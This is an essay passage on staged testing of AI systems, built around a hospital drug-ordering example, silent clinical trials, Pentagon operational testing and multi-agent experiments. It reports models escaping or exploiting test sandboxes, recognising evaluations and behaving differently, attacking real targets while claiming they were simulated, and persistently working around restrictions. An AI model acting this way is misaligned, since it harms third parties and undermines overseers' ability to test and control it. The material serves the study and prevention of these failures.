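AI developers similarly test models by weakening a barrier and seeing whether the model takes advantage. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports one such test, in which the AI company Anthropic weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate a program. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. The drop from Mythos 5 looks like a large improvement, though how well it predicts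 ordinary use depends on whether the model behaves the same way when it doesn't think it is in a test.

### When a model recognises the test

A wing in a wind tunnel cannot detect that it is being tested, but people notice tests, and advanced AI models increasingly do too. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

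A model's output doesn't always show whether it has recognised a test, so Anthropic also examines the model's internal states. In automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading these states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that recognising a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice or action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

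The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a much higher figure using a different measure. In its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An alignment evaluation tests whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. The two percentages are compatible because the tests were different and because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior.

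If a thousand test runs produced no dangerous action and reviewers discarded the 43% in which recognising the test shaped a choice, 570 runs would remain. If they discarded the 96% in which the model considered that it might be in a test, only 40 would remain. Discarding the 96% is probably too strict, but discarding only the 43% could still be too lenient, because the internal readings may miss some cases and the runs that a model fails to recognise as tests may differ from real use in other ways.

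Reviewers need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of this effect. The model might behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reproduced the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

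Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right to me as a working rule for any gate, since the model may have chosen what to do first and used the simulation as an excuse afterwards, and it could also mistake real use for a test. Good behaviour deserves more caution. If a model behaves well in a test it has recognised, that is useful evidence that it can follow the rules, but it doesn't show that the model will follow them in real use.

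Testers can make a test harder to recognize by removing obvious clues. A hospital simulation is easy to recognize as a test if its patients all have names like "Test Patient 14" and round-number results. Past notes with the identities removed would be more convincing. Testers can also run the same cases with and without an explicit statement that this is a test. If the results barely differ, there is some reason to trust them, although a model that already treats both versions as tests would produce the same pattern. A later silent trial on live notes gives a better comparison.

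### When a test causes harm outside its boundary

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown security flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests.

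OpenAI's models defeated a barrier, whereas in Anthropic's incidents there was no barrier to defeat. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests, and that a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet although Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some that also involved internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January but went unnoticed until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity.

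UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real targets. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding monitoring during runs and reconsidering how it designs tests.

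Containment should therefore be an entry condition for system testing, with its own evidence, like the version number of a component. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sets the right standard, which is that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Good results in earlier stages can't replace that. Before a test begins, the team should be able to show that:

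- **The boundary is real.** Someone other than its builder has tried to reach the outside from within. A note in the instructions that there is no internet access proves nothing.
- **The boundary suits this model.** A barrier that held an earlier model may not hold one that is better at finding security flaws.
- **Someone can stop the run.** Monitoring works while the test is in progress, and the team has practised shutting it down.
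- **The task has a way out.** The model can report that it is stuck. In one case that UK AISI describes, testers had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model's attempts to cheat went beyond the institute's own systems, though they did no damage.
- **Warnings lead to a pause.** Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments before they reached Hugging Face.

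These conditions make tests less realistic. An agent without internet access can't show how it would use the internet, and an obviously sealed environment may be easier to recognise as a test. The team can recover some realism by adding connections to a closed environment one at a time, first to copies of outside services and then, if there is a strong reason, to a short list of real ones. For the most dangerous capabilities, the team may have to accept never testing under fully realistic conditions and limit its claims about the system accordingly.

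Testing the hospital's assistant could accidentally hurt someone. If a forgotten connection links the copy of the patient record to the live pharmacy, an overdose ordered for an invented patient could join the real queue. Before the first simulated day, a tester should send a harmless, clearly labelled order through the whole system and ask the pharmacy whether it has arrived.

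## Operational testing: real users and real conditions with limited consequences

In operational testing, the hospital's assistant is moved from the unused ward to real patients' notes. The pharmacists have other orders waiting, and results arrive late. Because a mistake can now hurt someone, teams usually introduce a system gradually and give its output more influence at each step.

| Step | What happens to an order the assistant proposes | What the step can newly reveal |
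|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Researchers record it, and the ward staff never see it | Errors on current patients' notes, and on data that arrive late or incomplete |
| Supervised use | Staff see it and respond to it, but a second qualified person checks every order before a nurse acts on it | Delays, extra work and screens that people misread |
| Limited use | Staff on two wards use it without the second check, and can switch it off | Habits that form only when people depend on the system |

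A silent trial, in which the assistant's proposals are hidden from doctors, needs careful design. The assistant has to work from the data available when a doctor would need its proposal. If researchers run it each evening on the day's completed records, it will use kidney results that had not arrived when the doctor made the decision. The doctors also have to stay unaware of the proposals. Otherwise they may change their own orders, and researchers can't tell whether the assistant matched the doctor's judgment or influenced it. Finally, the team needs a rule for when a researcher notices that the assistant has flagged an allergy the doctor missed. The researcher should warn the doctor and record the exception, because staying silent to protect the experiment would put the patient at risk.

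Supervised use is expensive because it takes two people to do the work of one. The hospital also learns little from it about careless approval, because pharmacists may read an order differently when they know a colleague will check it after them. A period of limited use therefore follows, even when supervised use has gone well.

### A silent trial of a kidney model

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto of a model for infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. Some cases clear up without treatment and others need surgery. To tell them apart, doctors usually repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, sometimes with further tests that involve needles, catheters and radiation. The model estimated from ultrasound images whether a kidney was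 obstructed. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery.

The model scored 0.90 for telling obstructed kidneys from unobstructed ones in images held back from the original data, on a measure where guessing scores 0.50. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients' scans while the doctors treated them as usual, without seeing the predictions. On 523 kidney scans from 150 children, the score fell to 0.50. At the threshold the team had chosen, the model labelled every kidney as obstructed. It therefore caught 100% of the obstructed kidneys but cleared none of the others, so a summary that reported only the first figure would have made the model look excellent.

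The researchers considered three possible causes. The new patients were younger, at an average of 35 weeks instead of 61. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. And the images looked different, even after the same processing. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs first, the score rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial, with 711 scans from 202 children, in which it scored 0.91.

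Someone could probably have found this fault outside the clinic by saving one scan in both formats and comparing the model's answers, but only if they had thought to try it. The silent trial exposed the fault without anyone suspecting file formats and without any child having an unnecessary operation.

The second trial also left open how the model's warnings would affect patients' care. The model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys but cleared only 54% of the others. With 75 obstructed scans and 636 unobstructed ones, about four in five of its warnings would have been false alarms. Depending on how surgeons responded, a false alarm might lead to an operation or just to one more scan. A silent trial can't show which, because the surgeons never see the warnings.

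Kwong and colleagues also checked for bias, and report that the model caught over 90% of obstructed kidneys in every group they examined. But only six of the obstructed scans in the second trial came from girls. A model that missed a third of obstructed kidneys in girls would still catch all six about 9% of the time, if the scans were independent. (The researchers also say that the model cleared more than half of the unobstructed kidneys in every group. Their own table gives 48% for children with swelling on the left.)

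The team used the waiting time to ask families what they thought of using AI in their child's care. Of the 44 who replied, 68% supported it, while some of the others feared it would replace contact with the doctor. The questionnaire had not been validated, but it gave the team an idea of what they would have to explain to parents.

In a silent trial, doctors don't see the model's predictions, so the predictions can't influence the outcomes used to evaluate it. That advantage disappears once doctors start using the model. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, so a false alarm that led a surgeon to operate could be counted as a correct prediction.

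### Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics

In Thailand, Google tested a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The system could in principle return a result within ten minutes and identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy.

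*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines how the system fitted into the work of 11 clinics. For eight months, the researchers regularly visited the clinics, watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), by the lead researcher, explains that this fieldwork ran alongside a study of the system's performance in patients who had agreed to close observation and medical supervision.

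The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its designers had set it to refuse poor images to protect its accuracy, but the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who couldn't get time off work or had no car. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking photographs, and felt frustrated when the system rejected an image of an eye they believed was healthy. They also had to upload the images over slow internet connections. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

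The rejections are clearly an emergent property. Refusing to judge a blurred image is sensible for a component in isolation, but in a dim clinic in a country short of specialists, it can send healthy people on long journeys and use up appointments that other patients need. An accuracy score calculated only on accepted images would not measure these effects.

The researchers responded by changing the procedure around the model so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image together with the patient's medical records. Patients travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary. The researchers also saw benefits in the field. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede described her as "unstoppable" with the tool. Several nurses hoped to use the results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings, a use that nobody would have discovered from a set of test images.

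*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave results in real time, and a regional specialist also read every image as a safeguard. Judged against a separate panel of retina specialists, the system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the regional specialists detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

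So the supervisors missed more cases than the system they supervised. They may still have been a useful safeguard, because a second reader helps whenever the two miss different patients. But a team that treats the supervisor's opinion as the right answer will count some of the system's correct findings as errors. The hospital should have a third party judge a sample of orders and score the assistant and the supervising pharmacists the same way.

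Google continued with the project, and its *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that the retinal system has screened more than 200,000 patients.

### Typical users and independent testers

The fieldwork in Thailand was informative in large part because the nurses were the people who would use the system afterwards. Developers often test with more skilled users than the system will have in practice. *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, a section of the 2016 annual report from the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, describes an example from the US Navy. Highly skilled operators tried out a version of a ship's sonar during developmental testing and detected the test torpedoes effectively. When operators typical of the fleet used it in the operational test, it missed its performance targets. Ships depend on that detection to evade torpedoes.

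A recent randomised trial found a similar gap with medical chatbots. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes how researchers gave almost 1,300 volunteers written scenarios and asked what they thought was wrong and what they would do. Some volunteers consulted a chatbot, and the rest used any other method, usually a search engine. Those with a chatbot identified the problem about 35% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those using search tools. The chatbots did better on the same scenarios when tested alone, so a developer who had run only that test would have expected them to help. The scenarios were invented, so this was not a full operational test. The chatbots were the best available in late 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out a symptom that someone forgets to mention.

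For the hospital, typical users include the night shift and the temporary pharmacist who started on Monday. Asking for volunteers would probably attract mostly people who already like the idea. Trial users should also get the same training that later wards will receive. If the supplier's engineer stands behind the pharmacists throughout the trial and explains error messages, the hospital won't learn how well they can use the assistant without that help.

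Developers should be kept out of the test because they know which mistakes to avoid, often without noticing that they are avoiding them, and because they want the system to pass. American law bars manufacturers from taking part in operational tests of their own weapons, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by POGO, an advocacy group for government accountability. The tested weapons also have to come from the production line, and crews have to maintain them with the manuals that ordinary units will receive. Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 after a run of weapons failures, including rifles that jammed in combat.

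Independence is of limited use without enough people who understand the system. In May 2025 the US defence secretary ordered the test office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, although it was back up to 45 by September. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed tests and cancelled programmes. The remaining staff told government auditors that they were covering more programmes, often outside their background. The auditors' report, GAO (2026), concludes that the cuts constrain how deeply and widely the office can oversee weapons. The auditors identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a faulty system reaching troops.

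### How many problems only operational testing can find

The Pentagon's test office has published some of the few counts of how often operational testing reveals new problems. Its count for fiscal year 2016 covered 83 operational tests, 25 of which showed no significant problems. The other 58 revealed problems serious enough to count against the office's verdict on whether the system was effective, suitable for use in the field, or able to survive an attack. In 30 of the tests, at least one of these problems was previously unknown.

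| Significant problems in the 2016 tests | Number |
|---|---|
| Known before the operational test | 130 |
| New, but developmental testing should have found them | 35 |
| New, and not in that category | 14 |
| Total | 179 |

These figures fit poorly with the idea that each stage exposes different properties. Only 14 of the 179 problems (8%) seem to have needed an operational test to expose them, about one such problem for every six tests. If operational testing did nothing else, a programme with a limited budget might do better to spend the money on more thorough earlier tests.

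The count understates the value of the stage, however. Some of the known problems were known only in part. The year before, testers of a ship's self-defence system had seen faults during the contractor's tests, and the programme gave them low priority. According to DOT&E's 2015 figures and examples, the operational test then showed that those faults could make the ship miss incoming cruise missiles. In 2016, the agency responsible for a missile defence system had concluded that replacing some obsolete parts made no difference to how it functioned. A test of the full system showed that the replacements made it less suitable for use. In both cases engineers already knew about the fault or the change, and learned from the operational test how much it mattered. (Why programmes enter operational testing with known problems is a question about gates.)

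The count also leaves out every problem that earlier tests found and engineers fixed, so 8% is not the share of all of a system's problems that only realistic use can reveal. It also weights all problems equally, although one of the 14 could be worse than the other 13 combined.

The 35 problems that should have been found earlier are more useful to a planner. One concerned a helmet display for pilots of the CV-22 Osprey aircraft. Developmental testers had tried the display's daytime colour module only in limited environments. In bright sunlight and bright urban conditions, it made pilots less aware of their surroundings. Testing in realistic conditions revealed the fault, but developmental testers could also have tried the display in bright sunlight. Similarly, the Navy could have had a few ordinary operators try the sonar much earlier.

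This explains an apparent contradiction in DOT&E's 2016 findings. New problems were most often found because testing switched to realistic environments and users, yet more than two-thirds of them could have been found without an operational test. Teams can introduce some realistic conditions early. The claim about stages holds for conditions that can't be introduced earlier, such as habits that take weeks to form or the full production hardware. The test office's next director made much the same argument in DOT&E's *FY 2017 Annual Report*, calling for more operational realism in developmental testing.

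Some problems are hard to classify as emergent or not. On one Marine Corps helicopter, crews had to restart the missile-warning and protection system to clear its faults. The manual gave the time for each step, so anyone could have calculated the total. But people only recognized during a realistic test that restarting the system could leave the crew at risk for an extended time during a combat mission.

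The classification also depends on judgement. The 2016 report gives a cabin pressure fault on F/A-18 fighters as an example of a problem that earlier tests could not have found, because those tests used modified aircraft without fully representative hardware. Yet the 2015 report says that cabin pressure problems had appeared in an earlier combined test, where people took them for isolated events. The underlying hardware fault may have been new even though the symptom was familiar. Hindsight can also make a fault look easier to find than it was, and an office that wants better developmental testing has some reason to judge that such testing should have caught a problem.

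Results from 2015 and 2014 were similar. In 2015, 48 of 75 operational tests revealed significant problems, and 29 revealed previously unknown ones. Of that year's 20 new suitability problems, seven came from poor reliability in an operational environment and seven from training and documents. The 2014 figures cover programmes instead of tests. DOT&E found 69 significant problems in 33 of 48 programmes, 42 already known and 27 new. It judged that 11 of the new ones could not have been found earlier. That is 16% of the 69, twice the share in 2016, but the numbers are so small that the difference may be due to chance.

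Few later counts are available for comparison. The 2017 report still has a section on late discovery of problems, but the DOT&E *FY 2018 Annual Report* has no such section in its table of contents. The figures therefore come from weapons of about a decade ago, and the proportions could be quite different for a system built around a learned model.

Problems found in an operational test also have to be fixed, and the fixes tested. A year later, only six of the 45 systems with significant problems in the 2015 tests had all their fixes in place and confirmed by another operational test. Another 21 had some or all of their fixes, but further tests revealed new problems or the same ones again. A plan for this stage needs time and money for at least one repeat test.

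### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a limited trial of a general-purpose model that could work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI gave the model to some of its own staff under monitoring, and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. The failures were serious, so OpenAI paused the trial and later resumed it.

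The failures involved persistence. When earlier models ran into a restriction, they stopped and went back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It could also take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. Controls that examine one action at a time are poorly suited to catching such behaviour, as are tests too short for it to develop.

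OpenAI withdrew access and made several changes before restoring it:

1. It turned the incidents into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission.
3. It built a monitor that follows the whole course of a session and can pause it until the user has looked at what is happening.
4. It gave users a better view of what the model had done.
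5. It replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place.

In the replays, the safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low-severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often.

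The replays are weaker evidence than they may seem. A safeguard built in response to a set of incidents should catch those incidents, but it may not catch a different failure. A team can better estimate how it will handle new failures by building it without looking at some of the incidents, then testing it on those. The model also might not misbehave the same way twice, as OpenAI acknowledges, so a replay without trouble doesn't always mean that a safeguard worked. The weeks of renewed use are better evidence, but OpenAI doesn't report the number of users, sessions or hours, so an outsider can't tell how much the absence of serious incidents shows.

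OpenAI's staff were also neither typical users nor independent testers. This matters less than it did with the sonar, because the failures came from the model's behaviour and not from clumsy use. It matters more for detection, because people who build AI models are probably quicker than most to notice that a session has gone wrong, and customers might leave the same session running.

### The risk of limited use

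A company that discovers dangerous behaviour through limited use has already let it happen, and pausing the system can't always reverse the harm. In one incident from OpenAI's account, work that the model should have kept inside the company became public, and outsiders used it before OpenAI could withdraw it. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but a different kind of leak could have been much worse.

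OpenAI replies that tests will never match real use perfectly, and that no fixed set of them can anticipate every behaviour. If so, some failures will appear only in use, and it is better for a few monitored users to encounter them than millions. Because the company started with a few users, it could notice the problems, stop, and improve the tests and safeguards before giving anyone else access.

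This is a good argument for limited use before a wide release, but not every failure found during that period had to wait until then. Most of the Pentagon's new problems should have been found earlier, and the incident in which OpenAI's model made its work public happened during an internal evaluation. Longer tests in a well-sealed environment might have revealed at least some of the same persistence before staff used the model. OpenAI has drawn a similar lesson and now wants its evaluations to reflect the length of real tasks.

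The argument also assumes that a small group of users means little harm. This is roughly true of the hospital's assistant, which can harm only patients on its two wards, but an AI agent with internet access can affect people far outside the group even if it has a single user. OpenAI's models did so when they reached Hugging Face from inside a test. The team therefore has to limit what such an agent can reach as well as who can use it.

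Being able to stop the trial protects people only if someone will do it in time. On the two wards, any pharmacist should be able to switch the assistant off without asking permission, and the hospital should decide in advance which events will stop the trial automatically, such as a seriously wrong order reaching a patient. Someone also has to decide what happens to orders already in the queue. After two months with the assistant, staff may be slow at the old way of ordering, so the hospital should practise switching back during a busy shift, with extra people on hand.

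Those who bear the risk should know about it as well. The patients in Google's study had agreed to take part, but a patient who arrives on one of the two wards at three in the morning has not, and may be in no state to refuse. The hospital can exclude the most vulnerable patients at first, but then the trial will provide little evidence of how the assistant performs for them, and they may have the most complicated prescriptions. Adding them later, under supervision, is slower but gives the hospital that evidence.

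Some systems are too risky to test on even a small group of users, because the first serious failure could spread beyond the group or be impossible to undo. The team can instead extend the silent trial, or have a person check every output for as long as the system is in use. Either way, the team will learn much less about how people behave once they rely on the system, and it should not claim otherwise.

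## Testing systems of AI agents whose behaviour does not follow from their parts

Once the dose checker has passed its own tests, the hospital doesn't test every dose again at each later stage. This saves a great deal of work, but it relies on two conditions, which Richard, Frase and colleagues set out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026):

- **A part behaves after assembly as it did in its own tests.** If it behaves differently, the difference is limited, and testers can trace it to the way they connected the part.
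- **The behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and their specified interactions.** In other words, the system is composable.

Ordinary systems sometimes break these conditions too. Ariane 5's guidance unit had worked on Ariane 4, and the digoxin order went wrong between two programs that each worked correctly on its own. In both cases, engineers could have prevented the fault by writing down a missing fact, such as the rocket's trajectory or the unit of a dose. This helps much less with AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and often memory.

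Suppose the hospital replaces its single language model with a team of agents. One summarises the patient's notes, another chooses drugs, a third plans when to give them, and a lead agent combines their work into orders. The dose checker, the interface and the pharmacist stay. In component tests, the drug agent reads summaries that the testers prepared. On the ward, it reads whatever ordinary prose the summary agent has just written, and has to work out what "kidneys a bit off, watching" means for a dose. Nobody can specify that message in advance, because the summary agent writes it while the system is running.

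Memory makes the problem worse because, after a month on the ward, the drug agent has notes that it didn't have during testing, and they influence what it does. If the four agents share a memory, one wrong entry can change how all of them behave at once, and comparing one agent with another won't reveal the error.

Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO military bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified eight assumptions that these practices make about the system under test, including composability, and argue that agents weaken all eight. They base this argument on the descriptions of the methods, supported by about a dozen interviews, and acknowledge that they did not test it empirically. They also couldn't see classified work or the informal habits of good testers.

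### Four ways a team can differ from its agents

Richard and colleagues describe four ways in which a team's behaviour can depart from what tests of its members suggest.

**Emergence within the assembly** is behaviour that nobody can trace to one agent. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* describes experiments in which teams tended to average the views of experts and non-experts instead of giving the experts more weight, and larger teams did this more. It is reasonable for each agent to listen to its colleagues, but the team can then fail to use its best agent's knowledge. Averaging also made the teams more robust against hostile members. Emergence can also defeat safeguards. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained harmful output 43% of the time by combining two models, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

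**Outputs can conflict when the team combines them**, even if each is valid. The drug agent might choose a tablet that patients must take with food, while the timing agent schedules it for a morning when the patient is fasting before surgery. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) give a related example from their interviews with experts in *VITAL*, a framework for validating agents in drug development. One component correctly reads what a clinical trial needs, and another correctly retrieves each site's past patient enrolment. The final ranking of sites can still be misleading if the hand-off between the components omits the sites' current capacity.

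Errors spread between agents, and may look more reliable each time one repeats them. The summary agent might write that a rash "could be" a reaction to penicillin. The drug agent shortens this to "penicillin allergy", and the lead agent rejects the best antibiotic without any sign that the allergy was a guess. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar case in forecasting, where later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs of agent teams often finish without an error signal, which makes such mistakes easy to miss in a log.

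**Configuration**, meaning how designers connect the agents, can matter as much as the agents themselves. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the choice of framework, the software that links agents into a team, affected performance about as much as the choice of model. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* tentatively suggests that a team's configuration can indicate which kinds of failure are most likely. Testers would still need to test the team, but this would help them decide where to look first.

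### Experiments with teams of agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams running in seven frameworks for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They studied 150 of these records closely to build a list of 14 types of failure, then used a language model to label the full set. Its labels agreed with those of human experts 94% of the time, according to Buteau in *multi agent systems fail like organizations*. Meiklejohn reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026) that failure rates ranged from 41% to 87% across the frameworks.

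The 14 types fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in an earlier, smaller version of the data, 42% of failures came from how designers had specified the system, 37% from misalignment between agents, and 21% from poor checking of the result. Only the misalignment failures clearly depend on agents interacting, and testers might find some of the others in an agent working alone. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches each group to a place for a check: the instructions each agent receives, the hand-offs between agents, and the criteria for calling the joint work finished.

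The models in this research included GPT-4 versions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current teams. But Cemri and colleagues predicted that better models alone would not remove the full range of failures (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026), and newer experiments support that prediction.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight programmers who could not message one another. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients,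 28 had sepsis, and reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 comes to an average of $1,445 per patient.

The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model they used, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The order of the models changed on a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A tester could not have predicted how a team would behave on one job from how its model behaved alone, or even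 from how the team behaved on the other job.

To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. On the sepsis job, the single agent's average advantage across the five models was 24 points, but only 4 after accounting for these three behaviours. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, and it resembles the hospital staff who each assumed that somebody else was checking units. But the labelling model had access to each run's outcome, so it may have found more negligence in runs that ended badly, despite instructions not to reason backwards from the result. On the news job, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

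Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers looked specifically for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification for the whole system with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis job, this brought the teams back into the single agents' range. On the news job, Opus 4.6 still ended 8 points short. All the models came from one company, so it is unclear how well the remedy works for other companies' models.

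Those nine agents had a common goal, whereas in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each agent served a different user, and the users had to share something scarce. The study covers 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models and usually 20 runs of each scenario for each arrangement of agents. The researchers chose requests that a current model could handle on its own, so that poor results would reflect poor coordination more than a lack of ability. The table compares one agent serving all the users with a team whose members could exchange messages, all using Claude Opus 5.

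| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of the finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for releasing software | Value of the released changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

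In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group order or made a group booking. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

The teams failed in different ways. When agents shared a computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, although the larger teams also faced different scenarios. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Messages had opposite effects in different settings. Teams sharing a computing budget collapsed without them, but in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 did better without messages (81%) than with them (70%). An integration tester who added the message channel in only one of these settings would have drawn the wrong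 conclusion about the other.

At least one of the failures was a fairly ordinary timing fault. In the personal-assistant setting, among team runs that ended in an order, the user's request was sent to the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of runs, but that agent had the message when it ordered in only 47–67%. The usual integration tests, with messages that arrive late, could have exposed this fault.

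Both experiments deliberately created conflicts between goals or users, so they show that large gaps can occur but not how common they are. A gap also isn't inevitable. Opus 5's clinic team rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent, after the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. The researchers had to see the team fail before they knew it needed those instructions.

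### Narrower claims and tests of the exact assembly

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods can't support a broad claim that a system of agents is safe, but could support narrower claims as the methods mature. They borrow the idea of limiting the claim from self-driving cars, whose makers state which roads, weather and speeds a car can handle. For the hospital, a suitable claim might be that four named agents, with fixed instructions and tools, propose acceptable orders for adults on two wards when the dose checker and a pharmacist review every order.

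The experiments suggest that such a claim has to be narrow. It must name the task, because Mythos Preview's team did nearly as well as the single agent on one job and far worse on another. It must also name the number of agents, because agents in a team of four may take part readily while those in a team of sixteen mostly wait. If the lead agent can recruit a fifth agent or connect to a new database at will, the ward may soon be using a team that nobody has tested, so the hospital should fix the list of agents and tools and have ordinary software refuse anything else. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, though a hospital may not miss it much.

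Testers can then run the complete team that the ward will use. They can give it normal cases and also plant errors at the hand-offs, for instance by changing "possible allergy" to "allergy" in the summary agent's message, then record how far each error travels and who catches it. The 14 failure types from Cemri and colleagues can serve as a checklist of errors to plant. Testers should judge the steps as well as the final order, because a team can ignore the kidney result and still reach a correct order by luck. Language models can help to read the long transcripts, but Richard and colleagues cite a comparison with expert judgements in which no model judged well on every type of task, so the hospital should check a sample of transcripts by hand.

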